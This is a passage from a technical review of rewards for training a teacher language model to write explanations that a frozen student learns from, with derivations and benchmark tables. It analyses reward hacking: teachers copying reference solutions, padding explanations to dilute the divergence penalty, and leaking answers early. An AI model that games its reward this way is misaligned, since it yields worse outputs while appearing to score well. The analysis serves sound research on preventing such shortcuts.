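These results are strong evidence against the product but much weaker evidence against the mean probability. On the proofs, the mean probability was within 0.01 of the best reward, and on MATH it had the highest accuracy for most probable answers. Its clearest disadvantage was higher perplexity on short answers. But perplexity favours the log-probability rewards, because they train the model on almost the same quantity. The comparison on long texts relied entirely on perplexity, and nobody judged whether the proofs were correct.

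The two papers' results therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that the likelihood of a whole answer fails when answers are long, and Yu and colleagues never trained a model with log-probability as the reward. The results do conflict on short answers. With sampled answers, Yu and colleagues found that RLPR beat VeriFree by four points on average, while Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that the product beat the mean probability by six points on MATH.

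Several differences in method could explain this conflict. Yu and colleagues used a larger model, filtered out uninformative questions and had language models grade many of the answers. Kwiatkowski and colleagues accepted only exact matches and also trained the model directly on the reference answers. *Checking the Checkers* warns that the same method gets different scores in papers with different graders, so comparisons within a paper are more reliable than comparisons between papers.

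*GeneralThinker* adds a smaller piece of evidence for log-probability. Before adding their token-level correction, Piao and Park compared the plain log-probability reward with a correct-or-incorrect reward on the same training data. The two rewards gave almost identical accuracy in mathematics and science (31.49% and 31.48%), but log-probability was better on all four general benchmarks, averaging 36.37% against 34.56%. They tested the model's most probable answers, the condition in which Kwiatkowski and colleagues also found log-probability competitive. They did not test a reward based on raw probability.

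### What carries over to a separate student

In all of these experiments, the model that computes the reward is also the model being trained. Its reward can rise because its reasoning improves, or because it becomes more likely to give the reference answer after any reasoning. In the version that Kwiatkowski and colleagues used, the training signal for a log-probability reward has a separate part for each:

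log P(answer | reasoning) · ∇ log P(reasoning) + ∇ log P(answer | reasoning).

∇ stands for the direction to change the model's weights. The first part reinforces reasoning that makes the answer probable, and the second trains the model to write the answer itself. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the second part can damage reasoning. If the model reasons that there are 7 apples but the reference answer is 6, it is still trained to write 6.

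Freezing the student eliminates the second part. The losses on sampled answers and the gains in perplexity both describe changes in how a model answers. Since a frozen student's way of answering does not change, these results are poor guides to how a teacher would develop.

When trained with log-probability rewards on long texts, the models of Kwiatkowski and colleagues almost stopped reasoning. On the proofs, the Qwen model's reasoning shrank from 226 tokens to between 5 and 9, and training became little more than supervised learning of the reference text. Using a frozen student prevents much of this shortcut, because the student cannot learn to predict a solution without help.

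Training could still push the teacher towards short explanations. Even before training, the models tended to give the reference answer a higher log-probability after shorter reasoning on the same question. Kwiatkowski and colleagues reduced the problem by first training a model to predict answers that followed reasoning. Its reasoning then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, although its perplexity was no better than with supervised learning. Bespoke Labs similarly trained the student that scores the teacher's explanations on long reasoning followed by solutions.

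The problem with long solutions also applies to a separate student. Suppose three explanations give a 300-token solution mean log-probabilities of −0.10, −0.11 and −0.12. The products of the token probabilities are then about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴, 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. Kwiatkowski and colleagues used an algorithm that does not divide by the standard deviation, so rewards this small had almost no effect. GRPO does divide by it, which would scale the rewards up, but the result would still be distorted.

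| Reward | Advantage of the first explanation | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | 1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |
| Product | 1.41 | −0.66 | −0.76 |

The second explanation is halfway between the others in mean log-probability, but its product is nearly as low as the third's. In a group of 64, a product reward would mostly reinforce the single best explanation and barely distinguish among the rest. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) also considers log-probabilities more practical for long references. It describes another solution, NOVER, which rewards each output by its rank within the group, so the size of the gaps doesn't affect the reward.

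For long solutions, the logarithm is clearly better than the product for training the teacher. We don't know whether it is also better than the mean probability, because none of these experiments trained a teacher with a separate frozen student. The mean would be less sensitive to odd wording in the solution, but also less sensitive to an answer token to which the student still assigns almost no probability.

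In one test, Yu and colleagues used different models to write the reasoning and to score it. Qwen models of several sizes scored another model's responses, which human annotators had marked as right or wrong. The test measured how often a right response scored higher than a wrong one to the same question. *Checking the Checkers* reports that on general questions this happened about 90% of the time when the score was the mean probability, compared with 69% for a model trained to check answers and 61% for fixed rules. Even a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters did better than the trained checker.

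This is encouraging for using a small student as a scorer, but the student in teacher training has a harder task. Yu and colleagues tested only whether the score could separate right responses from wrong ones, on just 50 general questions. A teacher that can see the solution will seldom argue for a different answer, so its student mostly has to rank explanations that all point to the right one. Wording then affects the ranking more. The student scores one fixed text, and an explanation can make that text more probable by clarifying the problem or simply by using the same words.

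## Why the student's likelihood alone rewards copying, and the penalty that prevents it

The surest way for a teacher to use the same words as the solution is to repeat the solution in its explanation. Language models readily continue a repetition, so the student then gives each solution token a probability close to 1. If that probability is 0.98 for every token, the solution score is about −0.02, well above the −0.29 that explanation A earned in the earlier example. But the explanation contains no reasoning, and a new student will have no solution to copy on a test.

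Cetin and colleagues expected this problem and confirmed it by training a teacher without the plausibility penalty. The teacher learned only to repeat solutions, and its explanations became much shorter. For the printing problem, it wrote out the whole reference solution in place of the reasoning.

New student models with 7 billion parameters then trained on these texts. The table shows their accuracy on AIME 2024, MATH 500 (competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), along with results for two other versions of the reward.

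| Teacher's reward | AIME 2024 | MATH 500 | GPQA Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher (original Qwen model) | 10.0% | 74.2% | 33.3% | 39.17% |
| No plausibility penalty | 6.7% | 63.8% | 31.8% | 34.10% |
| No minimum or maximum terms | 23.3% | 79.0% | 40.0% | 47.43% |
| Full reward | 23.3% | 82.8% | 42.4% | 49.50% |

Training on copied solutions left the student worse than no training. The loss is one problem out of 30 on AIME, but 52 problems on MATH 500. Each row comes from only one teacher and one student, but the 19-point gap on MATH 500 between the copying teacher and the full reward is much too large to come from chance in the sampled answers. The student probably learned to start with a finished write-up, giving an answer before working it out.

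### Charging for what the student could not have predicted

The penalty relies on the fact that a student without the solution could not have predicted a copy of it. At each position in the explanation, the training code compares two distributions over the next token. The teacher's distribution depends on the question, the solution and the explanation so far, while the student's depends only on the question and the explanation so far. If Dₖ is the KL divergence from teacher to student at the k-th of m tokens, the penalty is

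r^KL = (1/m) · Σ Dₖ + α · max Dₖ,

and the total reward is

r = r^SS − λ · r^KL,

with α = 0.01 and λ = 3. Cetin and colleagues chose λ in the same way as α.

The same token can incur a large or small penalty, depending on what comes before it. Suppose the teacher begins its explanation of the earlier range problem by stating that the smallest value is 4. The teacher, with the solution in its prompt, might give "4" a probability of 0.99, while the student gives it 0.02, so the divergence is about 3.8. If the teacher first rewrites the expression as (x² + 2)² and substitutes x = 0, the student might give "4" a probability of 0.95, and the divergence falls to about 0.02.

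The penalty depends on how much the two models' predictions differ, so a word can be improbable without being penalised. If both models give "Okay" and "Alright" equal probability as the first word, the divergence is zero whichever one the teacher writes. A penalty based only on how improbable the student finds each word would penalise both and favour the most predictable text. Differences in style can still increase the divergence. The reference solution to the printing problem begins "To solve this problem", whereas the scoring student learned to begin its reasoning with phrases like "Okay, let's see". Part of the penalty for copying the solution may therefore come from its style rather than from giving away the answer.

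GRPO's own KL penalty, which has a weight of 0.04, is separate and does not involve the student.

An invented case shows how the plausibility penalty changes the ranking.

| Explanation | Solution score | Average divergence | Largest divergence | r^KL | Reward with λ = 3 | Reward with λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied solution | −0.02 | 0.6 | 5 | 0.65 | −1.97 | −0.02 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | −0.29 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.12 | −0.65 | −0.29 |

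Without the penalty, GRPO would reinforce the copy. The reasoning earns the higher reward once λ exceeds about 0.5, so GRPO reinforces it at λ = 3.

Copying the whole solution incurs a large penalty because the explanation contains few other tokens to lower the average divergence. The penalty is much smaller for a long explanation that mentions the final answer in passing. Suppose an explanation of 3,000 tokens states the answer early, in five tokens with a divergence of 4 each. The average divergence rises by less than 0.007, which lowers the reward by 0.02. If the largest divergence also rises from 2 to 4, the reward falls by another 0.06. Revealing the answer then increases the total reward whenever it raises the solution score by more than 0.08.

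The maximum provides most of the protection in this example, but it would provide none if the explanation already contained a token with a divergence of 4. The ablation shows that removing the penalty leads to wholesale copying, but it does not measure how often the full reward fails to prevent a short leak.

### Padding the explanation to dilute its hard steps

If the penalty is averaged over the explanation, the teacher can also exploit it by adding tokens that the student predicts easily. This lowers the average without making any hard step easier to follow. Repeated text works especially well as filler because both models predict it easily.

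When Cetin and colleagues trained a teacher without the minimum and maximum terms, its explanations grew to almost twice the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on the same problems. Under the full reward, they were 39% longer than R1's. In the printing problem, the teacher trained without those terms found the right formula, then repeatedly checked it on the same small numbers of pages. Such repetitions became more common as training went on. The separate penalty of −1 applies only to explanations longer than 16,384 tokens, so it doesn't discourage padding below that length.

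The maximum discourages padding only indirectly, and padding can still raise the reward. For example, if an explanation has an average divergence of 0.05 and a maximum of 5, each contributes 0.05 to r^KL. Filler that doubles the length and adds no divergence halves the average, which raises the reward by 0.075. The maximum stays at 5 and would have to rise to 7.5 to cancel that gain.

But padding cannot lower the maximum, so the teacher can improve this part of the reward only by making the hardest step more predictable. Because GRPO compares explanations by their total reward, differences in the maximum also reduce the effect of differences in length. Longer explanations also have more chances to contain a very improbable token, which could raise the maximum.

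This incomplete protection may explain some of the extra length that remains under the full reward. Cetin and colleagues attribute that length to useful checks and alternative approaches that DeepSeek-R1 did not include.

Whether padding harms students is less clear. Removing the minimum and maximum lowered the student's average by about two points, but its AIME score did not change, and the difference on MATH 500 was 19 problems. A second pair of teachers could plausibly have given a different gap. It is more certain that padding increases computation, because longer explanations take more time to generate and to train new students on.

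### The reward as a bound on what the student could do alone

Combining the penalty with the solution score has a theoretical basis in variational inference, a set of methods for approximating probabilities that involve too many hidden possibilities to add up. Here, the hidden possibilities are the lines of reasoning a student might write before giving a solution.

Let q be the question, s the solution and t a line of reasoning, and let p stand for the student's probabilities. The probability that the student reaches the solution from the question alone is

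p(s | q) = Σ p(t | q) · p(s | q, t).

The sum runs over every possible text t, so nobody can compute it directly. Now let T(t) be the probability that the teacher, given the question and the solution, writes t as its explanation. Multiplying and dividing by T(t) gives

log p(s | q) = log Σ T(t) · [ p(t | q) · p(s | q, t) / T(t) ].

The right-hand side is the logarithm of an average over the teacher's explanations. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so

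log p(s | q) ≥ Σ T(t) · log p(s | q, t) − Σ T(t) · log( T(t) / p(t | q) ).

The first sum is the average log-probability of the whole solution after the teacher's explanation. The second is the KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's distributions over whole explanations, which equals the expected sum of the per-token divergences Dₖ. If the reward summed its terms over tokens instead of averaging them, with λ = 1 and α = 0, its expected value would therefore be a lower bound on log p(s | q). Because the student is frozen, log p(s | q) is fixed, and the teacher can raise the expected reward toward it but not above it.

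The gap between the two sides is KL( T(t) ‖ p(t | q, s) ), where

p(t | q, s) = p(t | q) · p(s | q, t) / p(s | q).

This last distribution is what we would get by sampling many of the student's attempts at the problem and keeping only those that end in the known solution. The gap is zero when the teacher's explanations follow the same distribution, so the ideal teacher reproduces the reasoning the student would have used to reach that solution itself. *In-Token Rationality Optimization* (2025) describes the same ideal as the reasoning a model would generate if it already knew the correct answer.

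Cetin and colleagues argue for their reward on intuitive grounds, without this derivation. In *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) show that reinforcement learning can maximise the bound by using log p(s | q, t) − log( T(t) / p(t | q) ) as the reward. They identify its two terms as analogous to the two terms of Cetin and colleagues' reward, which they call "intuitively designed", and present their analysis as its theoretical justification. The match is only approximate, because the published reward uses averages, a λ of 3 and the extra minimum and maximum.

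Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) used a similar objective in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*. They trained software agents that, in the teacher role, had access to a stronger model's actions. The teacher's objective was task success minus a weighted KL divergence from teacher to student. They included the divergence for much the same reason as Sakana AI, to favour successful behaviour that is already familiar to the student.

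### What seeing the answer does to a model's reasoning

*RAVR* (Lin, Zhao et al., 2025) uses the bound to train a single model as both teacher and student. The model acts as the teacher when the reference answer is in its prompt, and as the student otherwise. The paper starts from the formula for p(t | q, s), the probability of reasoning t given question q and answer s. This formula multiplies the student's probability of each line of reasoning by p(s | q, t) / p(s | q), so reasoning that leads to the answer more often than average becomes more probable. If the student's average chance of reaching the answer is μ, its average chance with reasoning drawn from the new distribution is μ + variance/μ, where the variance measures how much the chance differs between lines of reasoning. Knowing the answer therefore helps most when some of the student's approaches work much better than others.

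A real model with the answer in its prompt need not follow this formula. Lin and colleagues took 50 hard questions that a model with 1.7 billion parameters had failed in all eight attempts, gave it the answers, and asked it to derive the reasoning. GPT-5, a stronger model, judged more than half of the explanations to be coherent and to show no sign of access to the answer. In one case, the model had first chosen hydroelectric power as the most consistently productive renewable source. When given the correct answer, geothermal energy, it examined the limits of hydroelectric power more carefully instead of just asserting the answer.

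Its failures on some questions show why such a teacher needs training. Penaloza and colleagues likewise found that smaller models often had to learn to use privileged information before it helped them.

*RAVR* improved modestly on ordinary GRPO. After training on general questions, its model averaged 44.75% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.46% for GRPO. After training on mathematics, the averages were 45.02% for RAVR and 43.32% for GRPO.

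Lin and colleagues also removed the KL term and saw slight gains on the mathematics data, whereas Sakana AI's teacher collapsed without its penalty. Their result is weak evidence that a teacher with a frozen student could do without the penalty, because the setups differed in several ways. The *RAVR* prompt forbids the model from hinting at the answer or merely restating it, and the prompt for Sakana AI's teacher has no such rule. The model in *RAVR* also continued to practise answering questions without help, and its KL term trained the student role as well as restraining the teacher.

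### How λ and averaging change the ideal teacher

For other values of λ, still with summed terms and α = 0, the ideal teacher writes each explanation with a probability proportional to

p(t | q) · p(s | q, t)^(1/λ).

A hypothetical student has only three ways of approaching a problem. It uses a flawed method 89.9% of the time, which leads to the right solution one time in ten, perhaps because two errors cancel out. It uses a sound method 10% of the time, which leads to the right solution nine times in ten. In the remaining 0.1% of cases, it states the right answer first and then almost always writes the right solution.

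| Approach | Student's own use | Chance of the solution | Ideal teacher, λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed method | 89.9% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 49.7% | 81.1% |
| Sound method | 10% | 90% | 0% | 97.5% | 49.8% | 18.8% |
| Stating the answer | 0.1% | 99% | 100% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

With no penalty, the teacher always states the answer. With a small penalty, it almost never does and uses the sound method instead. A large penalty makes the teacher imitate the student, including its use of the flawed method. Even at λ = 1, where the reward matches the bound exactly, the ideal teacher uses the flawed method half the time, because the student often reaches the solution that way and the bound does not measure whether the reasoning is valid.

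A λ of 3 looks dangerously high in this table, but averaging over tokens makes the penalty much weaker than it appears. For a solution of n tokens and an explanation of m tokens, the reward without the minimum and maximum is

(1/n) · log p(s | q, t) − (λ/m) · Σ Dₖ.

Multiplying everything by n does not change how the explanations in a group rank, since they all share the same solution. After the multiplication, the summed penalty has an effective weight of λ · n/m. With λ = 3, a solution of 300 tokens and an explanation of 3,000, this weight is 0.3, in the range where the sound method dominates the example. An explanation that only copies the solution has as many tokens as the solution, so its effective weight is 3.

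Averaging thus helps to deter copying, but it also lets the teacher lower the penalty by padding, since every added token reduces the weight on all the others. Filler could never reduce a summed penalty, because no divergence is negative. However, a summed penalty would favour short explanations, including ones that leave out useful steps.

The effective weight also depends on the dataset. With a 10-token solution and the same 3,000-token explanation, the weight would be 0.01, and the ideal teacher in the example would go back to stating the answer more than 99% of the time. The maximum would partly counteract this, but the same value of λ may not suit both short answers and worked solutions.

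Zhou and colleagues also departed from the exact bound to handle long texts. Their method weights each line of reasoning by the ratio of the student's probability for it to the teacher's. Over thousands of tokens, this ratio varies enormously and depends strongly on length. They therefore used its per-token geometric mean, which makes the weights less noisy but adds some bias.

*RAVR* uses the average log-probability of the answer for a similar reason. It also rewards an explanation only if this average is higher than it is after the model's unaided reasoning.

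### Learning from the student's own successes

The ideal teacher under the bound rarely leaks the answer, but training may not produce that teacher. Zhou and colleagues report unexpected behavior in their pilot experiments with the bound, and warn that a model given the answer can collapse into shortcuts such as placing answer tokens in its reasoning. Once most of a teacher's samples contain these shortcuts, training has few better samples to reinforce.

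One way to prevent copying is to reverse the KL divergence used to train the teacher. In the original direction, the teacher writes explanations and training adjusts it according to their scores. In the reversed direction, the student writes reasoning without seeing the answer, and the teacher learns by supervised training to reproduce the reasoning that led to correct answers. Both directions have the same ideal teacher, but the reversed one gives the teacher no leaked answers to imitate, because the student never had the answer.

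It has a serious disadvantage on hard problems, though, because the teacher has nothing to learn from if the student never succeeds. Sakana AI set out to avoid this exploration problem. The choice of direction is therefore a trade-off between protection from leaks and a training signal where the student is weakest.

Zhou and colleagues compared their final models with Sakana AI's students on five mathematics benchmarks. Among models with 7 billion parameters, the four versions of their method averaged 47.92% to 48.99%, while Sakana AI's student averaged 47.57%. Among models with 32 billion parameters, their two versions averaged 71.22% and 72.01%, while Sakana AI's student averaged 70.43%.

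These small gains do not show that the reversed direction is better, because the students trained on twice as many examples, which combined DeepSeek-R1's original reasoning with the best of eight new texts per problem. A cleaner comparison within the same method supports giving the writer the answer. Without it, the average score of a 4-billion-parameter student fell from 55.72% to 48.18%.

The original direction can also narrow the range of a teacher's explanations. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) points out that this direction keeps the teacher away from reasoning that is improbable under the student, but does not make the teacher cover all the reasoning that is probable. A teacher could keep the penalty low by presenting the same familiar approach every time.

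*Multimodal Continuous Reasoning via Asymmetric Mutual Variational Learning* (2026) argues for combining both directions to reduce leakage. Its analysis covers models that reason in continuous vectors, so it may not apply to written explanations.

### Whether the penalty keeps new ideas out

If the ideal teacher only reweights the student's own reasoning, it cannot use reasoning to which the student gives a probability of zero. But language models give almost no text a probability of exactly zero, so the teacher can still introduce ideas the student finds unlikely. Doing so is worthwhile when an idea raises the rest of the reward by more than the penalty for being unlikely.

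Suppose the student would think of an idea once in a million attempts. Under the exact bound, the idea must make the solution about a million times more probable before the ideal teacher uses it regularly. A long solution makes this possible. If the idea raises the average log-probability of 300 solution tokens from −0.10 to −0.05, the whole solution becomes about 3.3 million times more probable, and the ideal teacher would include the idea roughly three times out of four. If the solution is a short answer that the student already gives 1% of the time, its probability can rise at most a hundredfold, so the ideal teacher would almost never mention the idea.

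The published reward penalises an unfamiliar idea less, provided that the teacher introduces it over several tokens. An idea with odds of one in a million adds a total divergence of about 13.8. In an explanation of 3,000 tokens, the average term then lowers the reward by only 0.014. If the entire divergence falls on one token, the maximum term lowers the reward by about another 0.35, assuming the largest divergence was previously 2. If the teacher spreads the divergence evenly over ten tokens, the maximum does not change. The penalty therefore favours explanations that prepare the reader for an unfamiliar idea, which is close to what Cetin and colleagues intended. However, the penalty is also small when the teacher leaks an answer gradually.

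Yang and colleagues compared texts from six teachers and found that moderately surprising text taught the student best, which suggests that text can be too familiar. The least surprising text had an average surprisal (negative log-probability per token) of 0.55 and brought the student to 47.6%, while the most effective had a surprisal of 0.65 and brought it to 52.0%.

A better predictor of the students' results uses each token's rank among the student's candidates. Useful texts tended to contain tokens that the student gave a low probability but still ranked near the top. The average rank divided by the average surprisal had a correlation with the students' results that averaged 0.86 in absolute value across five students.

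The plausibility penalty does not take into account how a token ranks among the student's predictions. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 1 and the student gives it 0.05, the divergence is 3.0, whether the student ranks the token second or fifteenth. A token ranked second probably belongs to an approach the student has learned but seldom uses, while one ranked fifteenth is more likely to be unfamiliar. A penalty that used rank might allow more of the useful kind of surprise, though the evidence from Yang and colleagues comes from selecting existing texts, not from training a teacher.

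In practice, the penalty also measures novelty for the scoring student, but other models later train on the explanations. Techniques that the scoring student knows from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning can be new to these ordinary Qwen models. Cetin and colleagues report that their explanations taught students new knowledge in Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The students did better than models that had trained on the puzzle by reinforcement learning. This suggests that the penalty leaves room for useful teaching, but Countdown requires only basic arithmetic and a good search, so it is a weak test of whether explanations can teach unfamiliar concepts.

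If the student is frozen, what counts as familiar to it also stays the same throughout training. In the method of Penaloza and colleagues, teacher and student share weights and usually train together, so behaviour that was once improbable for the student can later incur a smaller penalty. In early experiments, they trained the teacher first and the student afterwards, as Sakana AI does, and got worse results. In *RAVR*, which also shares weights between the two roles, the divergence between them fluctuated at first and then gradually fell.

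## How well students learn from the explanations

Students trained on the teacher's explanations scored higher than students trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about the same problems. Cetin and colleagues took the R1 texts from Bespoke Labs, which had already filtered and post-processed them, and described these texts as the strongest baseline. The table gives the percentage of problems each student solved. The full set has about 17,000 examples.

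| Student | Training text | AIME 2024 | MATH 500 | GPQA Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 10.0 | 74.2 | 33.3 | 39.17 |
| 7B | R1, 1,000 examples | 13.3 | 80.0 | 33.8 | 42.37 |
| 7B | Teacher, 1,000 examples | 20.0 | 80.4 | 41.9 | 47.43 |
| 7B | R1, full set | 20.0 | 82.0 | 37.8 | 46.60 |
| 7B | Teacher, full set | 23.3 | 82.8 | 42.4 | 49.50 |
| 32B | None | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 | 53.23 |
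| 32B | R1, 1,000 examples | 46.7 | 92.6 | 57.5 | 65.60 |
| 32B | Teacher, 1,000 examples | 60.0 | 94.0 | 60.1 | 71.37 |
| 32B | R1, full set | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 | 71.47 |
| 32B | Teacher, full set | 66.7 | 93.4 | 59.6 | 73.23 |

For the same student model and number of examples, training on the teacher's explanations gave higher scores on all three benchmarks than training on the R1 texts. The lead was larger with 1,000 examples (5.1 points for the 7B student and 5.8 for the 32B student) than with the full set (2.9 and 1.8 points). With 1,000 examples instead of the full set, students trained on the R1 texts scored 4.2 points (7B) and 5.9 points (32B) lower, while those trained on the teacher's explanations scored only about 2 points lower.

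The 32B results also show that a teacher can help a student more than four times its size. The student gained 20 points from explanations by a 7B teacher that could not have solved many of the problems itself. The student still scored below DeepSeek-R1, which averaged 82.87% and had written the solutions that the teacher explained.

### How much of the lead could be chance

Each student wrote one answer per problem, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. The 7B student's 2.9-point lead with the full set comes from one more correct answer on AIME, four more on MATH 500 and nine more on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions. The one AIME problem accounts for 1.1 of those points. If the two students' answers were independent, the standard error of the difference between their averages would be about 4 points, which is larger than the lead. The actual standard error is probably somewhat smaller,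 because both students answered the same questions.

The 32B student's lead with the full set is even weaker, at one, two and three questions. The differences are more convincing with 1,000 examples, where the 7B student got 16 more GPQA questions right and the 32B student solved four more AIME problems.

Twelve wins in twelve comparisons are unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the comparisons are not independent, because one trained teacher wrote all the explanations and the 1,000 examples are part of the full set. Cetin and colleagues also did not repeat the training with different random seeds. The 32B students had the added advantage of explanations selected from up to 16 per problem.

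Additional benchmarks gave a similar picture with one exception. LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, and OlympiadBench contains mathematics and physics problems in English and Chinese.

| Student | Training text | LiveCodeBench | LiveCodeBench, hard problems | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 31.9% | 3.3% | 35.9% |
| 7B | R1 | 36.1% | 1.6% | 43.3% |
| 7B | Teacher | 34.6% | 3.3% | 46.1% |
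| 32B | None | 48.9% | 9.8% | 46.7% |
| 32B | R1 | 71.1% | 26.2% | 60.3% |
| 32B | Teacher | 71.2% | 32.5% | 64.0% |

The 7B student scored higher on LiveCodeBench overall with the R1 texts, but neither set of texts improved its score on the hard problems. The 32B student did improve on the hard problems, where it scored 6.3 points higher than the student trained on the R1 texts.

All these scores date from 2025 and come from students in the Qwen2.5 family. Cetin and colleagues did not test students from other model families. Small models have since become much stronger. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured Qwen3-8B at 95.2% on MATH 500 without any extra training, higher than either of the teacher's full-set students. Even Qwen3-1.7B reached 92.6%. An improvement from 74% to 83%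 is therefore weak evidence that the same explanations would help a current model.

### Students that go on to reinforcement learning

Developers often use distillation to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. Cetin and colleagues tested this use by further training their 7B students on 1,389 competition mathematics problems, with rewards for correct answers. As a more direct alternative to their teacher, they also tested a 7B Qwen model that had learned to solve problems by ordinary reinforcement learning and then wrote out its reasoning for new students.

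| Training before reinforcement learning | AIME 2024 | MATH 500 | GPQA Diamond | Average afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 74.2% | 34.8% | 40.77% |
| 7B solver's reasoning, unedited | 10.0% | 71.0% | 34.8% | 38.60% |
| 7B solver's reasoning, edited by GPT-4.1-mini | 16.7% | 78.2% | 36.9% | 43.93% |
| R1 texts | 16.7% | 82.8% | 45.4% | 48.30% |
| Teacher's explanations | 26.7% | 84.0% | 40.9% | 50.53% |

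The teacher's student again has the highest average, but solving two fewer AIME problems would have put it level with the R1 student. Reinforcement learning raised the R1 student's average by 1.7 points, compared with 1.0 for the teacher's student. The R1 student's GPQA score rose from 37.8% to 45.4%, while the other student's fell slightly. The only evidence in this experiment that the explanations are better preparation for reinforcement learning comes from competition mathematics.

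The comparison with the 7B solver is a closer test of the central idea, that a model trained to explain teaches better than one trained to solve. The difference is nearly 12 points when neither model's text is edited, which is too large to come from only a few questions. But the teacher had first trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and had R1's solutions in its prompt, while the solver started from plain Qwen. Isolating the effect of the reward would have required giving the solver the same initial training.

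### Transfer to a new kind of problem

Cetin and colleagues used Countdown, the puzzle about reaching a target number, to test whether the teacher could explain a kind of problem it had not trained on. They generated 16,000 puzzles with solutions, and the teacher explained them without further training. A student that learned from these explanations did better on 1,000 test puzzles than models trained on Countdown by reinforcement learning.

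Direct reinforcement learning on Countdown brought little benefit. The model trained this way scored 50.8%, while a student distilled on the original mathematics and coding problems, with no Countdown examples, scored 49.2%. The puzzles solved by the R1 student and by the directly trained model overlapped by more than 98.5%. Cetin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had mostly taught the model to reason at length, which the other students had already learned through distillation.

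The teacher's student had an advantage, though, because it learned from 16,000 worked solutions, while reinforcement learning provided only a reward for reaching the target. Cetin and colleagues don't report two controls that would help interpret the result. Training a student on the solutions alone would show how much the explanations add, and training one on a large model's explanations of the same puzzles would show whether this teacher is particularly good at writing them. The experiment does support the narrower claim that the teacher can write useful explanations for a type of problem on which it was never rewarded.

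### Whether a higher reward means a better explanation

Cetin and colleagues also tested whether the reward itself identifies good explanations, which the benchmark results do not show. They had the teacher write 16 explanations for each problem after its warm-up but before reinforcement learning. They ranked each problem's explanations by reward and sorted them into 16 training sets, so that the first set held the highest-scoring explanation of every problem and the last the lowest. They then trained a new 7B student on each set. Students trained on higher-ranked sets did better, with a correlation above 0.89.

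This is the best evidence in the paper for the reward, because all 16 students had the same problems, solutions and author. But the correlation covers the whole range from best to worst, so a few very poor sets could produce much of it. An untrained teacher probably writes some explanations that are unfinished or badly formatted, and almost any sensible score would rank those last. It would be more informative to know whether the reward can distinguish good explanations from slightly better ones.

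The experiment also measures the reward on text that nobody had optimised for it. Training reinforces whatever raises the teacher's score, so the reward can stop tracking how well students learn, as it did when the teacher without a plausibility penalty learned to copy solutions. The results for the fully trained teacher suggest that the complete reward remained a reasonably good measure over 125 steps, but they don't show what would happen in a longer run.

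Cetin and colleagues also read examples in which the trained teacher's explanation scored much higher than R1's text. The low-scoring R1 texts often referred to tools such as a calculator or contained jokes, while the teacher's explanations added ways to check the answer. This is plausibly an improvement, since a student without a calculator learns little from a step that uses one. But the examples were selected, and nobody counted how often each difference occurred.

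The same experiment gives a rough idea of how much the reinforcement learning contributed. Training on the top-ranked explanations gave 90% of the improvement that R1's texts gave. If that figure refers to the average of the three main benchmarks, the student reached about 45.9%, compared with 39.2% for the original model and 49.5% with explanations from the fully trained teacher. On that reading, choosing among 16 explanations from a teacher with no reinforcement learning was enough to produce about two-thirds of the total gain.

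### The cost of writing with the answer in view

Other research gives a reason to doubt explanations written by a model that already has the answer. Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write reasoning for 935 mathematics problems. The prompt contained either the problem alone or the problem with its answer and a request for reasoning that arrives at it. They kept only texts with correct final answers and trained a separate copy of the same model on the texts from each type of prompt.

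| Qwen3-8B trained on | MATH 500 | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written without the answer | 95.1% | 71.7% |
| Reasoning written towards a given answer | 78.9% | 44.4% |

These figures are averages over three training runs. Shortening the first set to match the second left its student at 95.0%, so length does not explain the difference. Reasoning from two other model families also lowered a Qwen3-8B student's MATH 500 score by 14.8 and 10.2 points more when the models writing it had the answer.

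The main problem was that texts written towards an answer often stated it early. Lee and colleagues trained a student on the 438 texts that gave the answer within the first fifth of the reasoning, and it scored 64.2%. Deleting the one line that first stated the answer, typically 1.4% of the text, raised the score to 88.8%. This is worrying for Sakana AI's reward because a short early leak barely changes the average part of the plausibility penalty, and it raises the maximum part only if one of its tokens has the largest divergence in the explanation.

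Including the answer in the prompt lowered the student's score much less than telling the model to reach that answer. When the prompt asked the model to derive the answer first and then state it, the student scored 90.7%. With more neutral instructions, it scored 93.7% and 94.3%. Sakana AI's prompt asks for a detailed account of the thinking behind the solution, and training then penalises steps that reveal too much, so the teacher may avoid most of this loss.

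Cetin and colleagues compared the teacher's explanations with R1's texts, not with the same model's reasoning written without the answer, so their results cannot show whether seeing the answer makes the explanations worse to learn from. Their students improved, but might have improved more with texts written without the answer. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, a 7B model with room to improve went from 79.6% to 82.4% after training on texts written towards the answer, but to 89.7% after training on texts written without it. Lee and colleagues found substantial harm on MATH 500, where Cetin and colleagues' 7B student led the student trained on R1's texts by less than a point. They found no harm on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test, where that lead was largest.

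However, when Zhou and colleagues trained a writer to reproduce the student's own successful reasoning, removing the answer from the writer's prompt lowered the student's score by more than seven points. The answer seems to help a writer that has learned from reasoning done without it, but harm one that works backwards from it. It is unclear which description better fits Sakana AI's teacher. A simple test would be to measure how early its explanations state the answer, and train students on versions with those lines removed.

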